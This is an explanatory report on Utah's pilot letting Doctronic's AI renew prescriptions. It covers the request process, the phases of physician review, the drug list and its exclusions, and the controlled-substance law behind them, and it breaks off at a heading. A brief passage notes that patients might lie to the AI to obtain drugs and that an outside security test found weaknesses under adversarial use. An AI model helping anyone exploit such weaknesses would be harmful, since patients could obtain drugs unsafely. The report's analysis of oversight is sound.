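# Which drugs Utah's Doctronic pilot lets AI renew, and which it excludes

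## What the pilot allows the AI to do

Doctronic, an American company, already offers a free chatbot that answers medical questions and $39 video visits with physicians. In October 2025 it signed a contract with the state of Utah that lets its AI renew certain prescriptions, a task the law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The signed contract is public and is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. State officials called the pilot the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and much of the argument about the pilot concerns which drugs belong on that list.

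### Prescriptions, refills and renewals

A prescription often allows a number of refills, which are further supplies of the drug that the patient can collect from the pharmacy without anyone making a new decision. When the refills run out, the pharmacist needs a new authorization, called a renewal, and this is the step the AI performs. State officials and reporters often use "refill" for both, but the distinction matters because a renewal gives a clinician the chance to notice that the drug no longer suits the patient.

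In practice, clinicians may make little use of that chance. In the proposal attached to the agreement, Doctronic argued that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and that the paperwork still takes up their time. The company added that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. A patient who cannot get a renewal in time misses doses. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity.

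Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of a drug without the prescriber's authorization, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The patient must currently use the drug and have it on file at the pharmacy. The supply is limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the rule excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can abuse them or become dependent on them. The pilot lets software make the decision instead, for up to 90 days' supply at a time. The *Policy Memorandum* acknowledges that the two cases differ, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember the patient's history.

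A formulary is a list of drugs approved for some purpose, such as those an insurer will pay for. Doctronic's formulary is Schedule C of the agreement, and the AI may not authorize a renewal of any drug not on it.

### The sandbox and the signed terms

In a regulatory sandbox, a government sets aside particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn how a new product performs. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and put the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) in charge of it. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot set rules aside without the signature of the agency that regulates the field, which in this case was the Division of Professional Licensing.

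The division promised not to take enforcement action over Doctronic's use of AI to authorize renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreed terms, which is narrower than granting the AI a medical license. It gave a similar promise to the clinicians whose names go on the prescriptions, as long as they only lend their names and do not deal directly with the patient. Patients keep every right to sue. Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

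Within those limits, the AI may authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, including the dose. If a patient's blood pressure has risen and the current tablet is no longer strong enough, a physician has to adjust the treatment. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video. The agreement doesn't specify that number but refers to the accepted standard of care for each medicine.

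Sources give different dates for the agreement, but the signatures date it to October 2025. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, and Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, signed on October 23, and the last signature followed on October 24, when the 12-month term began. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, more than two months into the term. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April to object, it gave January 6 as the date of the agreement, while Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) puts Utah's authorization in December 2025.

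### One patient's request

A hypothetical patient in rural Utah has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on the list, at 20 milligrams a day for four years. She has no refills left, and her next appointment is seven weeks away.

The patient opens a free account on Doctronic's site, which checks that she is in Utah, and she names her drug and picks a pharmacy in the state. Before she can continue, the company must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how her data will be used and where she can complain, and she must acknowledge this. She then proves her identity, a check meant partly to stop one person from collecting several supplies through several accounts. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes users in January uploading an ID and a selfie, then paying a $4 fee. By July the service was free.

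The patient then photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug, dose and name, and compares the name with her verified identity. If it cannot read the details or match the name, the request ends and she gets an email address for technical support.

If the match succeeds, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that links prescribers and pharmacies. Her Surescripts record lists the drugs pharmacies have dispensed to her, with strengths, quantities and dates. If it shows that a doctor moved her to 40 milligrams last month, the photographed label is out of date, and the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

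According to the AI office's May memorandum, a Surescripts record does not reliably supply some of the information a full health record may hold: laboratory results, blood-pressure and heart-rate readings, diagnoses, drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries and the clinician's concerns. If a hospital doctor told this patient to stop lisinopril but nobody cancelled the prescription, it may still look active in the dispensing data.

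The AI's questions have to fill such gaps, and the agreement divides them into eight parts. The AI confirms the drug, the dose, how often she takes it and by what route. It asks what condition she takes it for and whether it is working, which for her probably means home blood pressure readings, if she owns a cuff. It asks about side effects, such as the dry cough lisinopril can cause, and about every other medicine and supplement she uses, to look for dangerous combinations. The sixth part covers changes in her long-term conditions, new medical events, and whether she has had the follow-up blood tests her treatment calls for. The last two cover allergies and any symptoms tied to the drug or the condition it treats. Doctronic also checks her details against First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, for interactions, allergies and contraindications (conditions or other drugs that make a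 treatment unsafe for a particular patient).

Apart from the photograph and the dispensing history, the decision depends largely on what the patient remembers and chooses to report. In May, the AI office recommended that Doctronic invite patients, on their first or second visit, to connect their health records or book a free video appointment. Patients could decline both, and the company would record why. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, lists better use of health records among the pilot's "enhancements".

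If her answers fit the clinical guidelines the system applies, the AI recommends renewal. If they conflict with one another, suggest that the drug is harming her, or make the case more complicated than the preset thresholds allow, the AI escalates the request to a licensed physician. She can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

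### Who checks, and when

Whether a doctor sees a renewal that the AI has approved depends on the phase of the pilot. The agreement lays out three.

| Phase | Patients covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

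During phase one, the AI is in effect drafting renewals for a doctor to approve. State officials refused the medical board's request to suspend the pilot, arguing in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That argument will no longer apply once phase one ends. The reviewers are also Doctronic's own physicians, though the AI office has since begun an independent evaluation.

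Later accounts differ from the signed agreement in several places, most of all on how drugs leave phase one. According to the AI office's FAQ, each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled, and the office must still approve each move. The FAQ gives the earlier rule as 250 prescriptions in total, but the count in the agreement is of patients, and one patient may renew three drugs. Under the new rule, doctors could stop reviewing a frequently requested group in advance while they continue to check a rarely requested one for a long time.

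Phase two covers 1,000 patients, and sources differ on how many of their cases a clinician will review. State officials told the board in April that a clinician would review each case soon after the prescription went out, which matches the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported instead that the company would sample 10% of cases. The AI office's director can amend the protocol in writing, but the FAQ's list of changes to the contract includes no such amendment, so the signed requirement is the better guide.

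The agreement also requires Doctronic to report several measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose later pilot covers only psychiatric drugs. Legion's AI must agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the two pilots.

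Doctronic's own page, as updated in July 2026, tells users that a human physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". That describes the later phases. At the time, doctors were still approving every renewal, which a patient reading the page could miss.

### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

Every dated account of the pilot places it in phase one. State officials said it was in that phase in April and again in May. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the same Associated Press story under another headline, Perrone (2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing all orders and that the company expected to move soon to full automation. Seven months into the partnership, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". Since then, neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced moving any group of drugs to phase two.

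The original term ended around October 24, 2026, and no available source reports whether it was extended. The agreement allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months at least 30 days before the term ended, which means by late September. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), a state law in force since May, allows up to two such extensions and requires the AI office to grant or refuse a request before the current term expires. If Doctronic requested an extension, the office should therefore have made a decision. The FAQ gives the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and adds only that continuation is not automatic and is up to the office. The Utah Department of Commerce's list of AI news releases does not mention an extension.

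If the AI office granted an extension, the pilot may run until October 2027. If it did not, the AI's authority to renew prescriptions in Utah has lapsed, and Doctronic had to submit a final report to the state by late November covering any patient harm, complaints and lawsuits. The office's annual report to the legislature, due before November 30, must cover the agreements the office has signed and should show whether it granted the extension.

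## The drugs on the list

Schedule C has 192 entries, listed alphabetically from acetaminophen (Tylenol) to vitamin E. Lisinopril, the blood-pressure drug in the example above, is number 114. Many of the entries are drugs that people take daily for years, but some, such as cough medicines, are for short-term symptoms.

Patients can read the list on Doctronic's web page *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, which adds brand names and sorts the drugs into 14 categories. The page had 190 entries in June 2026.

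| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and blood pressure | 42 | Lisinopril (blood pressure), atorvastatin (cholesterol) |
| Pain and inflammation | 26 | Ibuprofen (pain), prednisone (inflammation) |
| Digestive health | 19 | Omeprazole (acid reflux), ondansetron (nausea) |
| Mental health | 17 | Sertraline (depression), donepezil (dementia) |
| Women's health | 15 | Estradiol (menopause), several birth control pills |
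| Vitamins and supplements | 14 | Vitamin D, folic acid |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin (diabetes), levothyroxine (underactive thyroid) |
| Allergy | 11 | Cetirizine (hay fever), montelukast (asthma and allergies) |
| Respiratory | 10 | Albuterol (asthma), tiotropium (chronic lung disease) |
| Eye health | 8 | Latanoprost (glaucoma), olopatadine (eye allergies) |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin (enlarged prostate), sildenafil (erectile dysfunction) |
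| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban (blood clots), clopidogrel (heart disease) |
| Oral health | 2 | Chlorhexidine (gum disease), sodium fluoride (dental health) |
| Skin | 2 | Clobetasol (inflamed skin), hydroquinone (dark patches) |
| **Total** | **190** | |

The largest category includes the main kinds of drugs for high blood pressure. Lisinopril, benazepril, enalapril and ramipril reduce the body's production of a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Losartan, valsartan, irbesartan, olmesartan and telmisartan block the effect of the same hormone. Amlodipine, nifedipine, diltiazem and verapamil relax the vessel walls, while hydrochlorothiazide and chlorthalidone make the kidneys shed salt and water. Metoprolol, atenolol and carvedilol are beta blockers, which slow the heart. The category also includes five statins, which lower cholesterol.

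Eight drugs on the list treat type 2 diabetes, and all are tablets: metformin, glipizide, glimepiride, pioglitazone, sitagliptin, linagliptin, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin. A patient who takes metformin and injects insulin could renew only the metformin through the AI. A state spokesperson quoted in Pain News Network's *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills* confirmed that the program does not cover injected drugs, giving insulin and the weight-loss drug semaglutide as examples.

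Ten entries can be used for birth control. Six are pills that combine an estrogen with a progestin, the two types of hormone in most contraceptives. Xulane, a skin patch, and NuvaRing, a vaginal ring, also combine these two types. The other two entries, norethindrone and medroxyprogesterone, contain only a progestin.

Americans can buy a few dozen of the listed drugs without a prescription, including ibuprofen, cetirizine, omeprazole and nearly all the vitamins. Doctors still prescribe them, sometimes at higher strengths and sometimes because an insurer will pay only for a prescribed product. Patients would therefore have to go without fewer than the 190 listed drugs if nobody renewed their prescriptions.

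### Why the reported totals differ

Reports put the number of drugs at 190, 191 or 192. The signed list has 192 numbered entries, the same number Healthesystems gives. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the contract's limit at 191, and so does HLTH's *Utah Tests AI For Routine Medication Refills Through Regulatory Relief Program* (2026).

The 191 probably comes from Doctronic's own version of the list. An earlier copy of the company's page gives the total as 190 at the top but lists 191 medications. These match Schedule C except that the lidocaine patch, a numbing patch for pain, is missing. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* also gives the figure as 191, next to a Doctronic representative's description of the list. Neither the company nor the state appears to have explained the number,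 so it could be a miscount.

By June Doctronic had also removed a headache tablet that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital, a sedative whose legal status makes it a hard case, leaving 190 drugs on the list. The June page still included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, although the AI office had proposed removing it in the May memorandum after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about its risk. The office has since removed both drugs, according to its FAQ as of October 2026. The State of Utah slides for the medical board mention only one removal, probably because they predate the second.

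The current total depends on whether the lidocaine patch is counted. Schedule C includes the patch and has 190 entries without butalbital and flecainide. Doctronic's June page omits the patch and has 189 entries without flecainide. The FAQ's list of changes to the contract does not mention the patch, so the AI is apparently still allowed to renew it, even though Doctronic doesn't advertise it. Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* still offered "190 common medications" in late August.

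Patients have no easy way to check the latest version of the list. The FAQ refers anyone who wants a pilot's full list to the signed agreement, but the agreement Utah posted for Doctronic is from October 2025 and still lists butalbital and flecainide. Someone who takes flecainide could find it there and learn only during the request that the AI can't renew it.

### Anything not on the list is ineligible

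The AI can renew only the drugs listed in Schedule C. Nobody has to show that a drug is dangerous, or give any other reason, to leave it off the list. New drugs are ineligible until someone adds them.

Schedule C omits trazodone, an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe in low doses for sleep, though it includes doxepin and hydroxyzine, which both have insomnia among their listed uses. Trazodone isn't a controlled substance, patients take it by mouth, and most need no regular blood tests. The list also omits sumatriptan, one of the most common migraine drugs, but includes rizatriptan, which works in the same way. Neither the state nor Doctronic has published a reason for either omission.

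Sumatriptan may be missing from the list because it comes as an injection, as well as a nasal spray and a tablet, whereas patients take rizatriptan only by mouth. But the list includes other drugs that come in injected forms, so this is only a guess. Doctronic may never have proposed sumatriptan, or a reviewer may have removed it. A drug's absence from a closed list is therefore weak evidence that anyone considers it unsafe.

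Read literally, the agreement excludes some combination tablets even though it lets the AI renew each of their drugs separately. Valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide are both on the list, and many patients take them together in a single tablet. Schedule C has entries for hydrochlorothiazide combined with lisinopril, losartan and triamterene, but not with valsartan. The same reading excludes tablets that combine sitagliptin and metformin, two of the eight diabetes drugs.

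The list is easy to enforce. A pharmacist or state auditor can compare the name on a prescription with the list to see whether the AI was allowed to renew it. A rule against "high-risk drugs" would leave room for argument over which drugs qualify, and Doctronic would have a commercial interest in the outcome. The company also can't add a drug by itself, because any change to the agreement must be in writing and signed by both parties.

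The list applies only to the AI. Patients whose drug is not on it can book a video visit with a Doctronic physician, who may prescribe under the ordinary rules. The company's refill page also links to a service where physicians review prescriptions for Ozempic and Wegovy, both brands of semaglutide.

### What an entry leaves open

Each row of Schedule C gives a generic drug name, one or two conditions and a class such as "Cardiovascular". No row gives a strength, and only the lidocaine row gives a form (a patch, as opposed to a tablet, cream or injection).

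The list doesn't specify strengths, so it sets no upper limit on doses. This matters less because the AI may only repeat the dose that a clinician has already chosen. Doctors prescribe doxepin for insomnia at 3 or 6 milligrams a night and for depression at 150 milligrams or more, and higher doses carry greater risks, including dangerous heart rhythms in an overdose. The single entry for doxepin covers this whole range. A list that specified strengths could have included the sleep tablet and left the antidepressant doses to physicians.

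Norethindrone shows how the gap can confuse patients. The usual contraceptive pill contains 0.35 milligrams. Doctronic's page lists birth control as a use but gives the brand name Aygestin, a 5-milligram tablet for endometriosis and abnormal bleeding. A patient taking either product could reasonably conclude that the AI can renew hers, and Schedule C doesn't settle which one is covered because it lists only the generic name.

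Schedule C's entry for medroxyprogesterone doesn't specify a form, so it may conflict with the pilot's stated limits. The drug comes as a tablet, Provera, which treats problems such as irregular bleeding, and as an injection, Depo-Provera, which prevents pregnancy for about three months. Schedule C lists contraception as the drug's first use, which fits the injection, and Doctronic's page names both brands. Yet the company and the state both say that the program excludes injected drugs. The agreement contains no such exclusion, so the entry as written appears to cover Depo-Provera. Doctronic's software may well block the injection, but readers can't tell from the list whether it does.

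The list includes spironolactone for heart failure and high blood pressure, but dermatologists also prescribe it to women for acne. The closed-list rule refers only to medications, which suggests that a woman taking it for acne is eligible. The AI has to ask what condition she takes the drug for, but the agreement doesn't specify whether it should escalate the request or renew the drug as usual if her answer isn't one of the two listed conditions.

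The grouping of drugs into classes may have the greatest practical effect, because the threshold of 250 prescriptions for leaving phase one now applies to each group, and the FAQ does not define the groups. Schedule C has nine classes, while Doctronic's page has 14 categories. They differ most on the class Schedule C calls "Inflammation/Pain", whose 50 entries include the allergy tablet cetirizine, the asthma inhaler albuterol, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones over long use.

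If the AI office uses these classes, prednisone could become eligible to leave phase one after 250 renewals that were mostly for allergy tablets and inhalers, with almost no record of how well the AI handles prednisone itself. Doctronic's categories would separate the three, though prednisone would still share a group with ibuprofen. The office could insist on evidence about particular drugs before it approves a move, but the published rule doesn't require it.

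### Differing accounts of what is excluded

Officials, the company and reporters usually describe the list by the drugs it excludes, and their descriptions differ. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) gives one of the longest sets of exclusions, and the agreement has the shortest.

| Source | Controlled substances | Injected drugs | Short courses of antibiotics | Drugs needing regular laboratory tests | Also excluded |
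|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, October 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Medical Economics, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Pain and ADHD drugs |
| HLTH, January 2026 | Narcotics and stimulants | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Doctronic, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| May memorandum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Doctronic, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | ADHD drugs |

The only exclusion written into the contract is for controlled substances. The contract also says the program will focus on drugs with "low abuse potential and established safety profiles", but this is an aim and is too vague to settle whether a particular drug qualifies. The other exclusions describe what the finished list leaves out. If a description conflicts with the list, the list determines what the AI may renew.

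The painkillers that the pilot excludes are opioids, such as oxycodone, which are controlled substances. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics both reported that it excludes drugs for pain management, which is wrong if taken literally, because pain and inflammation is the second-largest category on Doctronic's page. Pain News Network, which writes for people with chronic pain, reported more precisely that the strongest pain relievers available through the program are prescription-strength acetaminophen and anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen.

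"ADHD drugs" is also a loose term. Most drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are controlled stimulants, but atomoxetine is neither a stimulant nor a controlled substance, so the June wording excludes it and the March wording doesn't. The change made no practical difference, since atomoxetine has never been on Schedule C. The state's page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the first exclusion more broadly, as "controlled or addictive substances".

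The disagreement over laboratory tests has more serious consequences. The May memorandum lists drugs that need routine tests among the exclusions, but the agreement and Doctronic's pages do not. The AI office relied on this exclusion when it decided not to require access to a patient's health records, reasoning that the list had already dropped the drugs for which a full record would matter most. Later in the same memorandum, however, the office recommends that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, three blood thinners on the list.

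Doctronic went back to its earlier wording after June. Its program page, updated in July, again excludes controlled substances, injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics, and its refill page had the same wording in August. Neither version matches the state's wording.

### Who chose the drugs

Doctronic wrote the first version of the list. Under the agreement, the company recommends a list to the state, and a title embedded in the signed file, "Doctronic Utah Formulary 09.25.25", suggests that the attached version dates from September 25, 2025, about a month before the signing. The company had proposed to cover "the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah", and how often doctors prescribe a drug seems to explain much of the list. Vitamin C and the laxative docusate are on it because doctors prescribe them often, even though few people would struggle to get them otherwise.

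Accounts of the review broadly agree but differ in whom they credit. According to an earlier version of Doctronic's page, the company's clinical team developed the list, independent pharmacists reviewed it, and the state approved it. According to the June version, the list was developed with Utah pharmacists and doctors. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the state had worked with independent doctors and pharmacists to reach the contract.

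The May memorandum has the most detail on how the list was reviewed. After Doctronic's internal review, several physicians and pharmacists licensed in Utah evaluated the list together with the Division of Professional Licensing. They recommended removing "several additional medications" that they considered riskier, and the state and Doctronic made the changes before the service began. The memorandum doesn't name the reviewers or the drugs, or give criteria for what counted as too risky.

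The changes probably came before the parties signed. Over a month passed between the signatures and the first renewals, which began in December 2025, according to a state spokesperson quoted by The Salt Lake Tribune. But if the reviewers had removed several drugs in that time, Doctronic's later page should lack several of the drugs in Schedule C. The earlier copy lacks only the lidocaine patch, which the reviewers are unlikely to have considered dangerous. They may have rejected trazodone or sumatriptan, but no published document shows this.

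Flecainide passed this review, but the AI office proposed removing it five months after the first renewals. The reviewers may have judged it acceptable as long as physicians approved every renewal, or they may have missed the problem. Without their reasoning, outsiders can't tell which, or whether the same judgment put other drugs on the list.

Utah has since added review steps for new proposals. According to the FAQ, independent clinicians, an advisory network and a working group of the Medical Licensing Board now examine each one, after which most applicants revise their plans several times. The board set up the working group in 2026, too late to review Doctronic's list before the first renewals.

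## Controlled substances and the potential for abuse

Controlled substances are the only drugs that the agreement itself excludes. The federal Controlled Substances Act sorts them into five groups called schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, so doctors can't prescribe them. Schedules II through V contain prescription drugs, with the riskiest in Schedule II.

| Federal schedule | Examples |
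|---|---|
| II | Oxycodone and fentanyl (pain), Adderall and Ritalin (ADHD) |
| III | Buprenorphine (opioid addiction), testosterone (hormone deficiency) |
| IV | Xanax and Ativan (anxiety), Ambien (insomnia), tramadol (pain) |
| V | Pregabalin (nerve pain), cough syrups with a little codeine |

Oxycodone, fentanyl and tramadol are opioids, Adderall and Ritalin are stimulants, and Xanax and Ativan are benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives. States also have their own schedules. The Utah Code largely matches the federal list, but it also controls a few products that federal law exempts or does not list, including two common drugs for headaches and nerve pain.

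The exclusion affects some patients who have little to do with drug abuse. Testosterone is in Schedule III because athletes and bodybuilders misuse it, so a man who takes it for a hormone deficiency can't renew it through the AI, although a woman who takes estradiol for menopause can renew her prescription that way.

### Why the pilot excludes them

Neither Utah nor Doctronic has explained at length why the pilot excludes controlled substances. Doctronic's proposal ties the exclusion to a focus on drugs with low abuse potential and established safety profiles. The AI office's FAQ cites only the established safety profiles of the drugs left in the pilots. That doesn't explain much, because doctors have prescribed oxycodone and Valium for decades and know their effects well. These two drugs differ from most of the listed drugs in their risk of abuse.

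The FAQ also says the office is less willing to test AI on tasks where a wrong answer could do more harm or be harder to undo. It adds that no use is permanently ruled out, so Utah could reconsider controlled substances if the evidence were strong enough.

Dependence, diversion and federal law probably matter too, although neither the state nor the company has cited them as reasons for this exclusion. A patient who has taken a benzodiazepine for months may feel anxious and sleep badly without it, even if the original anxiety has gone. The AI asks whether a drug is working, and an answer like "I can't manage without it" could mean that the treatment works or that the patient has become dependent. If the patient needs to come off the drug, a clinician has to lower the dose gradually, which the AI can't do.

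Dependence also makes a missed renewal dangerous. People who suddenly stop taking a benzodiazepine after long use can have seizures, and Utah's emergency pharmacy supply also excludes controlled substances. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), psychiatrist Sid Khurana described a patient in rural Nevada who might have to drive six hours to continue treatment if video visits were no longer enough. Doctronic cited rural doctor shortages to justify the pilot, but excluding controlled substances leaves out some of the patients those shortages endanger most.

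Diversion means passing a prescribed drug to someone else, usually by selling it. The pilot's checks would do little to detect it, because a patient who sells her oxycodone may have a genuine prescription, a verified identity and a matching dispensing record. Her own doctor may have noticed something wrong, but the AI office's May memorandum gives suspected diversion as an example of what a Surescripts record may not show.

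Utah separately monitors for abuse of controlled drugs through a state database. Pharmacies must report the controlled drugs they dispense to it every day, under the Utah Administrative Code's *Submission, Collection, and Maintenance of Data*. Prescribers must check it before they first prescribe an opioid to a patient, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Controlled Substance Laws*. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic's AI to check the database, and there is little need for such a check while the pilot excludes controlled drugs.

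Patients might also lie to the AI to get drugs. A patient would gain almost nothing by lying to get lisinopril, but could sell oxycodone on the street. The identity check partly guards against this, but Doctronic's proposal doesn't give this risk as a reason for its choice of drugs. An outside security test found weaknesses in the system under adversarial use, though the AI office says hard stops prevent the unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. Pharmacists provide another check, since no controlled drug should carry the AI-generated label.

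### Federal rules that Utah can't waive

Federal law would probably prevent the AI from renewing controlled substances even if Utah wanted to allow it. The federal rules for these drugs are much stricter than those for lisinopril. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces these rules, so the Food and Drug Administration's apparent willingness to leave the pilot alone wouldn't be enough to allow such renewals.

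Anyone who prescribes a controlled substance in Utah needs a state controlled-substance license and a DEA registration. Utah could waive its own license requirement for a pilot, but not the federal registration requirement. For controlled substances prescribed over the internet, the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 also generally requires the prescriber to have examined the patient in person at least once, as the DEA explained in the Federal Register (2022). The exceptions cover a practitioner standing in for a colleague and certain forms of telemedicine.

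During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government let practitioners prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine without first examining the patient in person. The DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) extended that exception through December 2026. A permanent system will begin on January 1, 2027, under the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). Practitioners with an additional registration will be able to prescribe Schedule III to V drugs to patients they have never met in person. Psychiatrists, hospice doctors and some other specialists can apply for a registration that also covers Schedule II. The DEA also made record-keeping and reporting requirements stricter, citing the risk of diversion.

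These registrations are for human practitioners, so the AI couldn't hold one. The physician whose name goes on the renewal might be registered, but the agreement protects that physician only if they don't deal directly with the patient. The federal exceptions are written for prescribers who do. Phase one probably wouldn't solve this, since a doctor who approves the AI's draft still hasn't examined or spoken to the patient. Of the likely reasons for the exclusion, this is the hardest to overcome, because it would apply even if the AI never made a mistake.

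### Pain drugs on the list

The list includes pain drugs, although some reports described them as excluded. Patients can renew acetaminophen and ten nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, which reduce pain and swelling: aspirin, celecoxib, diclofenac, etodolac, ibuprofen, indomethacin, ketorolac, meloxicam, nabumetone and naproxen. They can also renew duloxetine or nortriptyline for nerve pain and rizatriptan or rimegepant for migraine.

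The list also includes four muscle relaxants: baclofen, cyclobenzaprine, methocarbamol and tizanidine. It leaves out carisoprodol (Soma), another common muscle relaxant, which the body converts into an old sedative called meprobamate. Both carisoprodol and meprobamate are in Schedule IV. Baclofen isn't a controlled substance, but people who stop it suddenly after long use can have hallucinations and seizures. The schedules therefore don't identify every drug that causes physical dependence, partly because legislators and regulators also consider whether people want to abuse a drug.

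The pilot excludes opioids such as tramadol, which many patients consider a mild alternative to oxycodone. The list of drugs the AI can renew does include loperamide (Imodium), a diarrhea drug that is chemically an opioid. Very little of it reaches the brain at normal doses, but some people take enormous amounts to get an opioid effect or ease withdrawal, and doses that large can stop the heart. Since anyone can buy loperamide without a prescription, an AI renewal adds little to that risk. The list omits diphenoxylate, a prescription opioid for diarrhea that is in Schedule V when combined with atropine.

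### Butalbital and gabapentin

Butalbital, the sedative in a headache tablet on the original list, is a barbiturate, an older type of drug that benzodiazepines have largely replaced. Fioricet is the best-known brand that combines butalbital with acetaminophen and caffeine.

Butalbital, a barbiturate, is a federal Schedule III drug on its own. The law allows the DEA to exempt a product if its other ingredients remove the potential for abuse, and the test for butalbital dates from 1967. A product needs at least 70 milligrams of acetaminophen or 188 milligrams of aspirin for every 15 milligrams of butalbital. These ratios were meant to ensure that anyone who took enough to get high would first suffer unpleasant side effects from the other ingredient.

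Fioricet is exempt because each dose contains 300 milligrams of acetaminophen, more than the roughly 233 milligrams required for its 50 milligrams of butalbital. Fiorinal, a related product, combines the same amount of butalbital with 325 milligrams of aspirin. It remains in Schedule III because the exemption requires about 627 milligrams of aspirin for that amount of butalbital.

In 2022 the DEA concluded that the acetaminophen wasn't deterring abuse and proposed ending the exemption for all butalbital products. According to the proposal in the Federal Register, online pharmacies were advertising the exempt products because they could sell them without an in-person examination. Forensic laboratories recorded butalbital 3,122 times between 2010 and 2020, far more often with acetaminophen than with aspirin.

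These figures show that people were diverting the exempt products, but not that the problem was growing. Annual reports fell from 420 in 2011 to 105 in 2020. The acetaminophen products may also have appeared more often because pharmacies sold more of them, and the DEA had no figures for online sales.

The DEA doesn't appear to have carried out the 2022 proposal. In May 2026 its table of exempt products still listed 189 butalbital products. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) proposed removing only the 160 that companies no longer sell, and the DEA (2026) lists a final determination on them dated October 9. The products still on the market keep their federal exemption.

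Utah doesn't follow the federal exemption for certain butalbital products. The Federal Register lists Utah among at least 15 states that apply Schedule III controls to the exempt products, and the Utah Administrative Code also treats butalbital as a Schedule III drug. The original list therefore included a drug that Utah controls, even though the contract excludes controlled substances.

The agreement doesn't specify whether "controlled" refers to federal or Utah law, and whoever compiled the list may have checked only the federal schedules. But Utah law governs the contract, so the state's schedules are the natural standard. Doctronic may renew only drugs on Schedule C, and it must also follow its own proposal, which excludes controlled substances. On this reading, butalbital was never eligible, even while it was on the list.

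The AI office has not published its reason for removing butalbital. The legal conflict would be enough to justify the removal, but there is also a medical reason, since taking the drug often can lead to dependence and more frequent headaches. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have reported whether the AI handled any butalbital requests before the removal.

Gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain, was never on the list of drugs the AI can renew, even though federal law doesn't control it. It is among the most common prescriptions in the country, so it would seem an obvious choice for a company that set out to cover Utah's most prescribed drugs.

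In its *2023 CSCA Legislative Letter* (2023), the Utah Controlled Substance Advisory Committee recommended placing gabapentin in Schedule V after closely following its use and that of fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. The legislature agreed, and the change took effect on May 1, 2024, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Gabapentin Update* (2024). This probably explains why gabapentin is missing from the pilot's list of renewable drugs, though no published document confirms it.

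If so, someone checked gabapentin against Utah's schedules but missed butalbital. The gabapentin change was recent and the state had notified practitioners, whereas butalbital's status was older and easier to overlook. A state that copied Utah's list without checking its own schedules could make the same mistake, or exclude gabapentin for a reason that doesn't apply there.

### ADHD drugs and pseudoephedrine

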